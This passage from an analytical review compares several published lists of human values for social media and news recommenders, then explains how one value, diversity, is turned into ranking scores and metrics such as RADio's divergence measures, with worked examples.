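The paper later describes a less drastic approach, which Singh and co-authors proposed in 2021, for content that is fine in small amounts but may be harmful in bulk. The method calculates the share of "unhealthy" items in the sequence each user sees over time. It then averages the highest of these shares and uses the result as a penalty when training the recommender. In their tests, this reduced the share of unhealthy items both for the worst-affected users and on average.

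This seems better than a ban, because the user could still see some dieting videos and the platform would not need to diagnose anyone. But it does not remove the conflict. Somebody has to label dieting videos as unhealthy and decide how large the penalty should be, and a user who sincerely wants the videos will see fewer than she asked for.

The catalogue can't settle any of these cases because it doesn't rank the values, either explicitly or through its headings. Nothing in the paper supports placing the entries under legal and human rights above the rest, which would put expression and privacy above safety. The paper also notes that many platforms based their moderation rules partly on human rights principles.

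A fixed ranking would settle the cases, but often badly. If safety always came before expression, a platform would have to remove any post that made someone feel threatened, however unreasonable the feeling. Weights would be more flexible, but somebody would have to decide how much privacy to give up for a given chance of catching a disease early. Adding up people's preferences, as in the formula for W, doesn't avoid such judgements. Stray and colleagues point out that someone must still choose what people vote on, whose preferences count, and which rights other people's preferences may not override. In the dieting case, the result would depend greatly on whether the vote included all users, people who had recovered from eating disorders, or only the woman herself.

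It was sensible not to rank the values, but the catalogue could have made the conflicts between them easier to see. The main text discusses these conflicts, while the appendix treats each value separately. A designer who looks up mental health in the appendix will find ideas for features, but no warning that hiding content from a vulnerable user may also affect that user's liberty and privacy. An extra column listing the values most likely to conflict with each entry would have provided that warning without ranking the values.

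## How do other value lists compare with it?

The 2022 catalogue began with documents and experts. Other teams interviewed an audience, surveyed platform users in 20 countries, borrowed a theory from psychology, or pooled lists that already existed. If these methods led to mostly the same values, the catalogue would be harder to dismiss as the opinions of about 40 people who accepted an invitation.

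### The BBC's 14 human values

Kerlin (2021), in a booklet on the BBC's human values project, compares behaviour to the tip of an iceberg. A broadcaster can easily count what people watch, but it can't see the needs behind their viewing. Most people find it hard to say which need a habit serves, but they can usually say what they value, so the BBC's researchers asked about values to learn about needs.

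The team first read more than 100 academic papers, working with Salford University, and reviewed more than 50 sources of BBC data. It then studied people aged 16 to 34. In all, it held 20 in-depth interviews, five focus groups and seven workshops with cards, and collected more than 500 survey responses. In the card exercises, participants matched values to the stages of life at which they mattered most. In a final round, the team checked the wording with the same age group and asked how their priorities had changed and might change again.

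Six of the 14 values concern a person's own development and identity: achieving goals, growing myself, understanding myself, expressing myself, being inspired and having autonomy. Four depend on other people: connecting with others, belonging to a group, receiving recognition, and feeling impact, which means feeling that one's contribution is worthwhile. The other four are being safe and well, having stability, exploring the world and pursuing pleasure.

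Some of these headings cover more than their names suggest. "Being safe and well", for example, includes ownership of personal data, access to trusted information, and "stopping cues" that interrupt binge-watching. The booklet also gives design questions for each value, such as how to ensure that groups are fully accessible.

*Human values* (Kerlin, 2020), the white paper that the catalogue cites, makes the much larger claim that these values are inherent to people of every gender, ethnicity and culture, and that only their relative importance changes. Twenty interviews and a few hundred survey responses from people under 35 cannot establish that, so the claim has to rest mainly on the psychological theories that informed the project, including those of Abraham Maslow and Shalom Schwartz. The BBC list therefore drew on theory as well as on conversations with an audience.

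The BBC also wanted a measure of success to use alongside audience figures, so its researchers began writing a questionnaire about how far a product helps people fulfil each value, with several questions per value. Kristie To's *Psychometrics for Human Values* (2020) describes a pilot in which 468 people answered questions such as "To what extent does the BBC... enable you to learn new information?" Participants could understand questions about their personal values, but found them confusing when applied to the BBC. The word "togetherness" and the phrase "I feel as though I matter" caused trouble. The team ran six focus groups to improve the language. Better wording may not be enough, however, because it is hard to see how a product such as a weather forecast could help people feel that they matter.

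The BBC asked Javier Ruiz, a consultant on technology and human rights, for an independent review. In *Values not eyeballs*, Ruiz thought the questionnaire an improvement on counting viewers and hours, but warned against relying on an overall score. A service that scored 9 out of 10 on thirteen values and 1 on being safe and well would average about 8.4, higher than a service that scored 8 on everything, although many people would think the first unfit for use. Ruiz also warned that fixed pass marks invite manipulation, and that people may not notice when a product manipulates them or misuses their data.

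The BBC team has a separate questionnaire for organisations, which could catch some of what audiences miss. designswarm's *72 questions on digital human values* (2023) reproduces it. The questions, most of them yes-or-no, cover how an organisation runs its digital business and designs its services. An organisation answering questions about itself has reason to be lenient, so the two questionnaires would work better together than either alone.

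### The 14 Civic Signals

The BBC team asked what people value in their own lives, whereas Talia Stroud, of the University of Texas at Austin, and Eli Pariser led a project called Civic Signals to find out what makes a digital space good for the public. Their list also has 14 items, by coincidence, and the organisation New_ Public now promotes the project's results.

New_ Public's *Reintroducing the Signals* describes a two-year project that included a literature review, conversations with over 100 experts in fields from social psychology to urban planning, focus groups, and a survey of more than 20,000 people in 20 countries. According to New_ Public's *A New Year, A New Way of Meeting*, the project began with the literature and the experts, then used the focus groups and survey to validate the results. So the users mainly judged a framework that other people had drawn up. Such a survey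 can show that people reject an item, but it is much less likely to show that something is missing.

The signals fall into four groups:

- Welcome: invite everyone to participate, ensure people's safety, encourage the humanization of others, and keep people's information secure.
- Connect: cultivate belonging, build bridges between groups, strengthen local ties, and make power accessible.
- Understand: elevate shared concerns, show reliable information, build civic competence, and promote thoughtful conversation.
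- Act: boost community resilience, and support civic action.

*The Signals*, rosano.ca's notes on the project's primer, explains a few of these by phrasing them as questions. Making power accessible means enabling people in power to hear users. Elevating shared concerns means bringing them to society's attention. Community resilience means helping a community recover from a crisis.

The survey, run with the polling company YouGov in December 2019, asked people how important each signal was for the platforms they used and how well those platforms did on it. In July 2020 the team surveyed 3,368 of the respondents again, in Brazil, Germany, Malaysia, South Africa and the United States. New_ Public's *New Report! Digital Platform Experiences During the Pandemic* (2021) gives results for the "superusers" of Facebook, Facebook Messenger, Google, Instagram, WhatsApp and YouTube. For every platform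 and every signal, fewer than half of the superusers thought the platform did well. The highest score was 48%, the share of WhatsApp superusers who felt connected to other people and groups. The lowest was 6%, the share of Messenger superusers who thought it could help them get support after a crisis in their community. These two scores are for different signals, so they don't show that WhatsApp is better than Messenger.

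Priorities changed little during the pandemic. More people wanted platforms to help communities recover from a crisis and to help people become informed citizens. Slightly fewer thought it important for platforms to keep information secure, bring different groups together or involve citizens in solving social problems. In an interview with Kramer, *New_ Public Co-director Talia Stroud on Researching Platforms*, Stroud suggested that people may have room for only a certain number of priorities, so when one rises another has to fall. If she is right, the lower rating for security need not mean that people had become less worried about data leaks.

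Stroud also told Kramer that people in all 20 countries had similar basic hopes for their digital lives, but the signals they ranked highest varied by country and platform. She gave no figures for individual countries. Her finding supports using the same headings in every country more than ranking them in the same order. The evidence for shared headings is also weaker than it seems, because people in every country were rating the same 14 items.

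### Schwartz's 19 values, adapted for feeds

Schwartz's theory of basic human values describes motives that guide people across many situations, from friendships to voting. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adapted its most recent version to rank posts on X. They chose an existing theory partly because the number of possible values is enormous (an earlier project had collected more than 200,000 values, rights and duties). They wanted a small set that captures the main ways people's values differ, so that most specific values would be special cases of those in the set.

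Schwartz's theory arranges 19 values in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motive, while values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict. The table uses the theory's names for the values. Where users saw a simpler label, it follows in brackets.

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-directed thoughts (independent thoughts), self-directed actions (independent actions), stimulation (novelty), hedonism (pleasure) |
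| Self-enhancement (personal growth) | Achievement, dominance (power), resources (wealth), face (reputation) |
| Conservation (stability) | Personal security, societal security, tradition, rule conformity (lawfulness), interpersonal conformity (respect), humility |
| Self-transcendence (selflessness) | Caring, dependability (responsibility), universal concern (equality), preservation of nature (connection to nature), tolerance |

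The groups are not sharply separated. For instance, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues list humility under conservation but count it with self-transcendence when they discuss their results. One of the simpler labels, "personal growth", is also misleading. Here it covers power, wealth and reputation, but in the BBC list it means learning and developing skills, and the catalogue uses it in much the same way.

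Schwartz's theory is about people, so the team needed a way to apply it to posts. A language model reads each post, including any images, and scores it on all 19 values, from 0 if the post does not support the value to 6 if it strongly reflects it. A post that attacks tolerance gets the same 0 for tolerance as an unrelated post. When participants compared two versions of their own feed, they could pick out the one ranked by a given value in 76% of trials, but the rate ranged from 100% for preservation of nature to 47% for interpersonal conformity.

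The main attraction of Schwartz's list is that, unlike the catalogue, it has a structure that predicts conflicts. His circle of values shows, for example, that giving more weight to achievement may reduce caring. But the circle covers only conflicts between motives. It doesn't cover a conflict between privacy and usefulness, because neither is among the 19 values.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues hope that most specific values will turn out to be special cases of Schwartz's 19, but accuracy is hard to fit among them. A false story about a missing child may express a great deal of caring and deserve a high score for it, and nothing else in the list would count against the story for being false. Schwartz's theory was never meant to judge whether posts are true, but this omission limits what a feed built only on these values can do.

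### Alexandria's library of 78 values

*Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the list longer by combining six existing sets of values. Its browser extension lets people choose which values to see more or less of on X. Four of the six people who worked on it also worked on the Schwartz system. Three of the sets come from general social science: Milton Rokeach's survey of values, Maslow's hierarchy of needs and Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture. The fourth is the 2022 catalogue. The other two describe what members value in Reddit communities and how people respond to posts, including tourism marketing, on the Chinese platform Weibo.

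The team kept a value only if it referred to the content of a post, could be recognized in a single post, and could be judged present without relying heavily on personal taste. "Compassion" met these criteria, while control over the recommender failed because it concerns the platform. Two researchers applied the criteria separately and then settled their differences.

The researchers next removed overlapping values. They collected about 480 posts from each of 100 users' feeds and had a language model label them for every remaining value. Across a sample of these posts, they then calculated the correlation coefficient r for each pair of values, which is 0 when the two have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise and fall together exactly. When r was at least 0.6, they merged the pair and kept whichever value came first.

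| Source | Values in source | After the three tests | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rokeach | 36 | 32 | 22 |
| 2022 catalogue | 31 | 24 | 10 |
| Reddit | 29 | 9 | 6 |
| Weibo | 28 | 24 | 23 |
| Hofstede | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Maslow | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 146 | 111 | 78 |

The full list in the appendix has 78 entries, which confirms the final size. The starting total is less certain. It is 145 in the main text, probably because that total includes 30 values from the catalogue, while the table has 31.

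The breakdown by source is unreliable. The appendix credits only ten of the 78 values to the catalogue, and one of those, "agreement", isn't in the catalogue. It credits eight other catalogue entries to Weibo, including mental health, progress and duty. Matched by name, 17 of the catalogue's 31 entries are in the final list. The paper also gives accuracy as its example of a catalogue value that the team dropped because it requires outside fact-checking, yet accuracy is in the final list.

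By the same count, 14 catalogue entries do not appear by name in Alexandria, including well-being, privacy, fairness, safety and freedom of expression. Some are probably covered under other names, such as "equality" for fairness and "safety needs" for safety, but privacy has no counterpart. A team that used Alexandria as its checklist would therefore miss some of the values that people most often raise in arguments about platforms. These omissions result largely from the three tests. For example, nobody can tell from one post whether a company respects its users' privacy. The tests also removed 20 of the 29 Reddit values, such as the size of a community, because people on Reddit often care about the group as a whole.

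Merging values because they appear in the same posts can combine values that are different. Replacing "happiness" with "cheerful" does little harm, but a different sample of posts or order of comparison could have produced a different library. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may merge values that some people would keep apart, but say that users need a list of manageable size.

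Many of the library's entries are not values in the catalogue's sense of things people consider important in life. "Asking for a better deal", "approaching others" and "adding humor" describe kinds of comment, and "spam, reposts, bots" is something most people want to avoid. The team counts as a value anything that a post can express and a user might want to adjust. This definition suits a control panel, but it makes the library's larger count, 78 values to the catalogue's 31, weak evidence that it covers more of what matters to people.

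Kolluri and colleagues cite two results as evidence that a large library of values is necessary. In interviews, 10 of 12 participants preferred the full library to a single set. In a separate experiment, 44 people had access to all 78 values, and 14 of them used even the least popular one, "committing". These results give the claim some support, but participants had only ten minutes with their feeds and on average adjusted nearly half the values, so many of them may have been trying things out.

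People who had seen only one of the six sets provided a better test of coverage. The team examined 84 answers in which these people named a value they had wanted but not found. Two researchers agreed that the full library contained a counterpart for 55 of the 84. The gaps included great wealth, queerness and allyship. Schwartz's list, which is a quarter of the library's size, does include wealth.

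### The lists side by side

The table matches the four lists to the 2022 catalogue. It compares only headings, so a dash does not mean that a subject is entirely absent from a list. The BBC list, for example, has no heading for privacy but covers personal data under "being safe and well". The matches are approximate, and some readers would match the headings differently.

| 2022 catalogue | BBC | Civic Signals | Schwartz | Alexandria |
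|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Being safe and well | Ensure people's safety | Personal and societal security | Safety needs |
| Agency, liberty | Having autonomy | – | Self-directed thoughts and actions | Freedom |
| Connection, community | Connecting with others, belonging to a group | Cultivate belonging, strengthen local ties | – | True friendship, collectivism |
| Care | – | Encourage the humanization of others | Caring | Care, compassion, empathy |
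| Diversity, tolerance | – | Build bridges, promote thoughtful conversation | Tolerance | Diversity, tolerance |
| Recognition | Receiving recognition | – | Face | Appreciation |
| Entertainment | Pursuing pleasure | – | Hedonism | Education and entertainment |
| Well-being, mental and physical health | Being safe and well | – | – | Mental health, inner harmony |
| Personal growth | Growing myself | – | – | Self-actualization |
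| Inspiration | Being inspired | – | – | Inspiration, awe |
| Self-expression | Expressing myself | – | – | Self-expression |
| Accuracy | – | Show reliable information | – | Accuracy |
| Knowledge | – | Build civic competence | – | Knowledge |
| Civic engagement | – | Support civic action | – | Civic engagement |
| Fairness | – | – | Universal concern | Equality |
| Tradition | – | – | Tradition | Tradition, history |
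| Environmental sustainability | – | – | Preservation of nature | Environmental sustainability |
| Duty | – | – | Dependability | Duty |
| Privacy | – | Keep people's information secure | – | – |
| Accessibility | – | Invite everyone to participate | – | – |
| Usefulness, transparency, progress, labour | – | – | – | Same four names |
| Control, freedom of expression, accountability | – | – | – | – |
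| Examples with no close match in the catalogue | Having stability, exploring the world | Make power accessible, boost community resilience | Dominance, resources, humility | Salvation, clean, spam |

Only safety has a heading in all five lists. Autonomy, belonging, care, tolerance, recognition and entertainment appear in four. Control, freedom of expression and accountability have headings only in the catalogue, and only Civic Signals has headings for access to power and recovery from a crisis. Usefulness, transparency, progress and labour appear only in the catalogue and Alexandria, which took them from the catalogue.

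The catalogue also drew on the BBC research, which in turn drew on Schwartz and Maslow, so a value that appears in all of these hasn't been independently endorsed by each. Civic Signals and Schwartz share safety, care and tolerance. This overlap is more informative because nothing in the published accounts suggests that either drew on the other, which makes these three the best supported of the recurring values.

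Even values that match well across lists can differ in meaning. The BBC asks whether a service helps people achieve their goals, whereas the Schwartz system checks whether a post expresses achievement. A post boasting about a promotion strongly expresses achievement without helping any reader achieve anything. Diversity also has two meanings. In the catalogue, it means a varied set of sources and cultural expressions, which only a whole feed can offer. Kolluri and colleagues excluded diversity of content for this reason. Their "diversity" entry means respect for cultural differences, which a single post can express.

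### How much does the method explain?

The differences between the lists seem to match the methods used to make them. The catalogue and Civic Signals relied heavily on experts, and both have headings for accuracy, privacy and accessibility. The BBC team talked to young people and ended with a list of personal needs, with no heading for any of these. These differences alone don't establish that experts care about institutions while ordinary people care about themselves.

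The Civic Signals survey counts against that conclusion. Its respondents were ordinary users too, and they agreed that reliable information and secure data were important. They were asked about platforms, whereas the BBC's participants were asked about their lives. A 25-year-old describing what matters in her life will probably talk about work, friends and health, and may never mention fact-checking, even if she would be angry to learn that her news app had misled her.

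None of the Civic Signals is about enjoyment, because Stroud and Pariser were asking about the qualities of flourishing public spaces. Yet when the team asked people what they had used platforms for during the pandemic, entertainment was among the answers. The BBC, whose business includes entertainment, has a heading for pleasure in its list.

Starting from theory makes a clearer difference. Schwartz set out to describe what motivates people, including motives that others might dislike, so his list includes dominance and wealth. Stray and colleagues were choosing values that recommenders might support, and a workshop of experts is unlikely to propose that a news feed should promote the desire to command others. A feed may still be full of posts that express this desire, and a designer who wants to reduce them needs a name for it. Starting from theory also explains why the Schwartz list omits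 the values of accuracy, transparency and control. People want these from an information service, but there is no particular reason for a general theory of motivation to include them.

Alexandria's selection rule matters more than its sources. Kolluri and colleagues began with almost everything in the catalogue, but dropped the value "control" because it could not be seen in a post. If they had scored whole feeds instead of individual posts, they could have kept diversity in its usual sense.

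The method explains some of the differences, but each team also asked its own question, and the published results don't show how much each factor contributed. A fairer test, which none of these teams ran, would ask a group of experts and a group of users the same question about the same platform, without showing either group a list first.

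## How does a listed value become a ranking target?

Operationalization means turning an abstract value into a definition, a measure and a change to the system. Diversity is a good example because researchers have taken it from political theory to working code. The 2022 catalogue defines diversity only briefly, which leaves nearly every decision to the team building the system.

### Seven steps

Stray and colleagues illustrate the process with a news service that wants its readers to understand several political perspectives and plans to recommend more diverse articles. The service is assuming that readers now see too little diversity and that seeing more would make them more tolerant. The evidence for both assumptions is mixed. For example, personalized news seems to be no less diverse than what human editors select, and some people reject opposing views. The first step is therefore to look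 for unintended consequences in earlier attempts to create tolerance between groups and in studies of the service's own users.

The second step is to develop a metric. Paid raters look at sets of articles and answer a question such as "Does this set of articles include constructive contributions from multiple perspectives?" Engineers then train a model on the answers to predict how raters would judge a new set. By this point the meaning of the value has shifted twice, first from political diversity to "productive" diversity, in which people disagree in ways that are ultimately constructive, and then to whatever raters recognize as productive diversity.

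Next, the team compares designs. It could keep the ranking as it is and show related articles from other viewpoints below each story, or it could change the ranking itself. If it changes the ranking, the fourth step is to build the model's prediction into the software. This is difficult because most recommenders score items one at a time, whereas diversity is a property of a set. Scoring whole lists takes much more computation.

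The fifth step is testing, first on old data and then in an A/B test, where a small random group of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. More diversity often increases engagement but sometimes reduces it, and then staff have to negotiate over whether the gain in diversity justifies the loss. After launch, the team sets a guardrail, a limit on how far any later change to the product may reduce diversity. The last step is monitoring. New ratings show whether the model's output still matches people's judgments, while surveys and long-term fieldwork can show whether readers have become more tolerant.

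The project was meant to make readers more tolerant, but nobody measures tolerance in the product until the end, and the methods for measuring it are far too slow to guide a daily ranking. In the meantime the team works towards the model's score, so it could meet its diversity target every quarter without making any reader more tolerant.

### The ranking score

A typical ranking score for user u and item i looks like this:

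score(u, i) = w₁p₁(u, i) + w₂p₂(u, i) + … + v₁s₁(i) + v₂s₂(i) + …

Each p is the predicted probability that the user will respond in a certain way, such as by clicking or sharing. Each s is some other signal about the item, such as the credibility of its source. At the Swedish public broadcaster, editors rate every story for importance, public service value and lifespan. The w's and v's are weights. Some systems combine these predictions and signals in a more complicated way.

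Suppose, with invented numbers, that a click has a weight of 1 and a share a weight of 10. Article A has a 20% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a share, so it scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. Article B comes from a political side that the reader seldom sees. It has a 15% chance of a click and the same chance of a share, so it scores 0.25 and ranks lower. If the designers add a bonus of 0.1 for articles from the less familiar side, B rises to 0.35 and overtakes A. The bonus raises B's score as much as ten more percentage points of click probability would. In setting it, the designers decide, perhaps without realizing it, how much predicted interest the service will give up for diversity.

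Adding a term like this bonus is one way to build a value into a recommender, and it works best for qualities that a single item can have. Designers can also impose a constraint, for example that at least three of the first ten articles must come from each side. The constraint applies no matter how popular the other articles are, but on a day with little news from one side it may push weak stories to the top. Designers can also leave the scores unchanged and adjust the order at the re-ranking stage.

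The remaining option is for staff to track the value as a metric, without building it into the software, and to reject any new version that lowers the metric too far. This gives the least control over any particular feed, but it suits measures that arrive slowly or cover few users, such as survey answers about well-being.

Someone still has to decide how the weights are set. Stray and colleagues describe a method that Milli and co-authors developed on Twitter data in 2020. Milli's team treated the rarely used "see less often" button as reliable evidence that a user did not value a tweet, and used it to infer how much value likes, shares and other common actions indicated. Another method, Bayesian optimization, automatically searches for weights that improve chosen long-term metrics. Designers using these methods don't set the weights directly, but they must still choose which button to trust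 or say which mix of results they prefer.

### Diversity as difference between items

The usual measure in computer science is intra-list diversity, which is the average dissimilarity between all pairs of items in a list:

ILD = average of (1 − similarity of i and j) over all pairs i, j

Similarity normally means overlap in words or topics. A list with one story each about football, tax, gardening and a film festival scores well on diversity, even if every story comes from the same political camp. Two columns that argue for and against the same tax bill score badly because they share so much vocabulary.

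This measure also separates recommenders poorly. In *RADio** (2024), Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues applied it to four neural news recommenders, using Microsoft News data. All four scored between 0.98 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 means no similarity. The researchers were not surprised, because a method that ignores synonyms will find little similarity between most pairs of news articles.

A designer could instead define similarity by political side, giving two articles a dissimilarity of 1 if they come from different sides and 0 otherwise. In a list of ten articles split 8–2, 16 of the 45 pairs are mixed, so the score is 0.36. A 5–5 split has 25 mixed pairs and scores 0.56, the maximum. Applied to politics, the formula therefore treats an even split as ideal, even though it looks neutral. That ideal may be right for some services, but the formula doesn't justify it.

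### Diversity as distance from a target

The legal scholar Natali Helberger, who co-wrote the catalogue, argued that the right kind of diversity depends on what a news organisation thinks democracy needs. She described four models:

- In the liberal model, people know best what they need, so a recommender should serve their own interests, even if those are mostly celebrity news.
- In the participatory model, citizens have a part to play in public life, so they should hear about the same important topics and see the main views in society in proportion.
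- In the deliberative model, people reach decisions by comparing arguments, so competing views should get equal space and a calm tone.
- In the critical model, powerful groups dominate public debate, so a recommender should give extra room to marginalized voices, including angry ones.

Vrijenhoek, Möller, Helberger and colleagues (2020) turned these models into five metrics in *Recommenders with a mission*. Calibration compares the topics and difficulty of recommended articles with those of articles the user has read before. Fragmentation measures how much the news events shown differ from user to user. Activation measures the strength of emotion in the articles, representation measures the balance of viewpoints, and alternative voices measures the presence of people from minority groups. They hold that no model is inherently better than the others and that each media company should choose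 according to its mission.

The five metrics had different scales, and most ignored the order of the articles. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, rebuilt them on a single formula. For each metric, the software works out a distribution for the recommendations, such as the share of articles that mention each party. It then calculates how far this is from a reference distribution, using Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q,

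D(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

where M is the average of P and Q, and H is entropy, a measure of how evenly spread a distribution is: H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x). D is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

If a reader's feed is 80% from one political side and 20% from the other, and the target is an even split, then M is 65/35. The entropies are 0.934 for M, 0.722 for the feed and 1 for the target, so D = 0.934 − 0.361 − 0.5, or about 0.073 bits. RADio reports the square root, about 0.27. If 80% of her past reading also came from the first side, and the articles available that day split 60/40, each model implies its own target.

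| Model | Target | Where the target comes from | Divergence of the 80/20 feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 80/20 | Her reading history | 0 |
| Participatory | 60/40 | The available articles | 0.035 bits |
| Deliberative | 50/50 | Equal space for each side | 0.073 bits |
| Critical | 40/60 | The available articles, inverted | 0.125 bits |

The liberal row extends the published calibration metric slightly by applying it to political sides instead of topics and difficulty, but the arithmetic is the same. If the company tolerated up to 0.05 bits, the same feed would pass under the liberal and participatory models and fail under the other two. An engineer therefore can't determine whether the feed is diverse until somebody chooses a theory of democracy and a tolerance. Vrijenhoek and colleagues did not intend RADio to supply thresholds.

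The order of the articles also affects the divergence. RADio gives the article at rank r a weight of 1/r, because people are less likely to look at items further down. Suppose a feed has ten articles, two of them from the less familiar side. If those two are at the bottom, they have 7% of the total weight, and the divergence from an even target rises to about 0.18 bits. Moving them to the top raises their share to 51% and brings the divergence close to zero. A company could therefore meet a deliberative target by moving two articles, even though eight of the ten would still come from one side. Whether this is a trick or a sensible response to how people read depends on how far down they scroll.

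### Does the number measure the value?

Construct validity is how well a metric measures the concept it is meant to measure. Stray and colleagues list several ways to check it. A metric should look plausible, cover all the important parts of the concept, agree with other accepted metrics of the same concept, and differ from metrics of other concepts. It should also be reliable, meaning that repeated measurements or different raters give similar results.

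The 2024 version of RADio's representation metric measures viewpoints by counting the politicians and parties that an article mentions. This looks plausible, but a column attacking a party adds to that party's share, and opinions that no party holds don't appear at all. Researchers could check the metric by asking readers to judge the same feeds, and by testing whether it just tracks the amount of political news. The 2020 paper left work on validity for the future. The 2024 article tests its metrics extensively, but mainly by varying the divergence formula, the rank discount and the length of the list. Those tests show how the scores behave, but not whether they capture diversity of viewpoint.

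The measure of alternative voices is much cruder. The software counts a person as a minority voice if it can't link their name in an article to a Wikipedia page. It would therefore classify a famous politician from an ethnic minority as a majority voice and an unknown passer-by from the majority as a minority voice. Vrijenhoek and colleagues call this approach "largely oversimplified", which is fair. The formula itself would work just as well with good data, but a company that used the published code would be measuring something closer to how obscure people are.

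Averaging can also make the metric contradict the definition it came from. According to the 2020 paper, a deliberative recommender need not show every reader the full range of opinion, as long as its recommendations are balanced overall. But the metric calculates a divergence for each user and then averages the results. If half the readers get an 80/20 feed and the other half get 20/80, the recommendations are perfectly even overall, yet the average divergence is still 0.073 bits. A team would then have to decide whether to follow the metric or the definition.

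The experiment on Microsoft News data also tested a recommender that chose the most popular articles and one that chose at random, alongside the four neural systems. The random one had the highest divergence on every metric, including 0.26 for representation, against 0.12 to 0.14 for the neural systems. This is puzzling because the 2024 article also says random selection should reflect the overall supply of articles, and representation is measured against that supply. The article doesn't resolve this, but it warns against concluding that a random recommender suits the critical model, even though that model calls for high divergence.

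A valid metric can also lose its validity once people act on it, a problem often called Goodhart's law. If party mentions improve an article's position, a publisher can add a token quotation from the other side to every story. The same number may also mean different things for different people. Older readers may read more slowly, for example, so their time on a page would overstate their satisfaction. Stray and colleagues add that people affected by a metric need to accept it as legitimate, so two metrics with nearly identical results may not be interchangeable. A panel of readers might accept a measure they had helped design but object to the same measure if it came from the advertising department.

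### The theory of democracy in existing metrics

Few technical papers name the theory of democracy behind their choice of metric. In *Diversifying for Democracy*, Møller Hartley and Petrucci (2024) tried to infer it from how researchers wrote about diversity. They examined what problem diversity was supposed to solve, and what solution was proposed, in each of 57 articles on news recommenders from computer science and the social sciences.

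In the computer science articles up to 2018, the main concern was that people get bored of seeing more of the same. In later articles, the concern was more about democracy, particularly filter bubbles, in which people see only what they already agree with. But researchers still mostly measured variety in topics, or in political views on a left–right scale. Møller Hartley and Petrucci conclude that these measures are implicitly linked more to liberal models of democracy than to deliberative or participatory ones. Their study is interpretive and does not count metrics by model, so it doesn't show what proportion are liberal.

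Møller Hartley and Petrucci seem to use "liberal" more broadly than Helberger does. In Helberger's version, a liberal recommender follows the user's own interests, and intra-list diversity would often pull it away from them. In the body of their paper, Møller Hartley and Petrucci connect exposure to varied topics with what the political scientist Jesper Strömbäck calls competitive democracy, in which journalism keeps voters informed and watches over politicians. On that reading, their conclusion is convincing, because a measure of topic variety shows whether a reader had a wide choice but doesn't show whether citizens can set the agenda or take part in a discussion.

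Their other objections apply to RADio as well. Nearly all the measures cover a single site, although a reader may follow politics in one app and sport in another. Adding politics to the sports app might only drive that reader away. The measures also favour hard political news over lifestyle journalism, which can also start public arguments. A reader who receives a diverse list may click on only one kind of story.

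### What one newspaper could build

Lu, Dumitrache and Graus (2020), in *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks*, describe how feasibility narrowed the choice of values at *Het Financieele Dagblad*, a Dutch financial newspaper where all three worked. They began with four editorial values: serendipity (surprising readers), dynamism (giving them fresh news), diversity (widening what they read) and coverage (getting readers for more of the paper's articles).

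A first study compared the top five recommendations for each of 115 users with the five articles that editors had highlighted on the front page. The recommendations were more varied by newspaper section (0.74 against 0.60) but less varied by author (0.87 against 0.93), because the model relied heavily on which authors a person had read before. Each user's recommendations covered 12% of the day's articles, compared with 30% for the editors' selection, but the recommendations for all users together covered 77%. Whether the system looks more or less diverse than the editors' selection therefore depends on which property is compared, and on whether one takes the view of a single reader or of the publisher.

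In interviews and meetings, developers, data scientists and journalists then identified dynamism and serendipity as both important and technically feasible. The team dropped serendipity from the live test to avoid showing readers poor rankings. Calculating diversity and coverage would have made pages load too slowly, because it requires information about many articles at once and sometimes about other users. The team kept dynamism because it was easy to build and unlikely to upset anyone. These are sensible reasons for an experiment on a live site, but they have little to do with which value mattered most to the newspaper.

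The team added dynamism by re-ranking:

new score = λ × S(u, a) + (1 − λ) × Dyn(a)

S is the original score for user u and article a, Dyn is higher for more recent articles, and λ was 0.5. From 25 November to 4 December 2019, 1,108 readers who had opted in received either the old ranking or the new one. Dynamism, the share of a list that changes from one update to the next, rose from 0.946 to 0.980. Serendipity and diversity also rose slightly. The researchers measured accuracy by how high clicked articles appeared in the ranking. It rose in one part of the site and fell in two, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

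Lu and colleagues conclude that they steered readers towards more dynamic reading without losing accuracy. The first half of this goes beyond their results, because this test measured how dynamic the lists were, not what people read. The second half is plausible, but a non-significant difference doesn't rule out a small loss. Their recency formula also loses its effect as the test goes on, because it takes the logarithm of the hours from the start of the study to an article's publication. With a natural logarithm, an article published one hour into the study gets 0.41 and one published after 24 hours gets 0.76. But a day's difference hardly changes the score later on, when articles published exactly eight and nine days in get 0.840 and 0.843.

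The study still illustrates how a listed value can be narrowed when it becomes a ranking target. Dynamism is not among the catalogue's 32 entries, and the closest entry is probably informativeness, which is partly about timing. A team that began with "inform the public" and ended with "prefer newer articles" would have had a good reason for each step but lost most of the original value.

### Newer systems

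Practical difficulties also held back RADio. According to the notes for *RADio-* (2024), a simplified release, the original code was slow and hard to reuse because it needed a lot of data preparation. Work from 2025 has tried to bring the metrics closer to the systems that choose articles.

*Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) applies them to candidate generation, the stage before ranking. This is a good place to intervene because a ranking model cannot show a viewpoint that an earlier stage has removed. Candidates have no final order yet, so the paper switches off the rank discount. It also measures frames, the angles from which articles present an issue, instead of mentions of parties. An article might present immigration as a matter of crime or of jobs, for example. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) also studies frames. Frames are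 closer to what an article argues than a list of the politicians it names, so they may address part of the validity problem.

But the metrics have changed meaning. In 2020, "alternative voices" referred to people from minority groups. *Democratizing News Recommenders* uses the same name for a metric that compares the frames in the candidate articles with those in the user's reading history. A feed could now score highly for alternative voices by offering a reader unfamiliar angles, even if they all came from well-known commentators. Anyone comparing results across papers needs to check the definitions, because metrics with the same name may measure different things.

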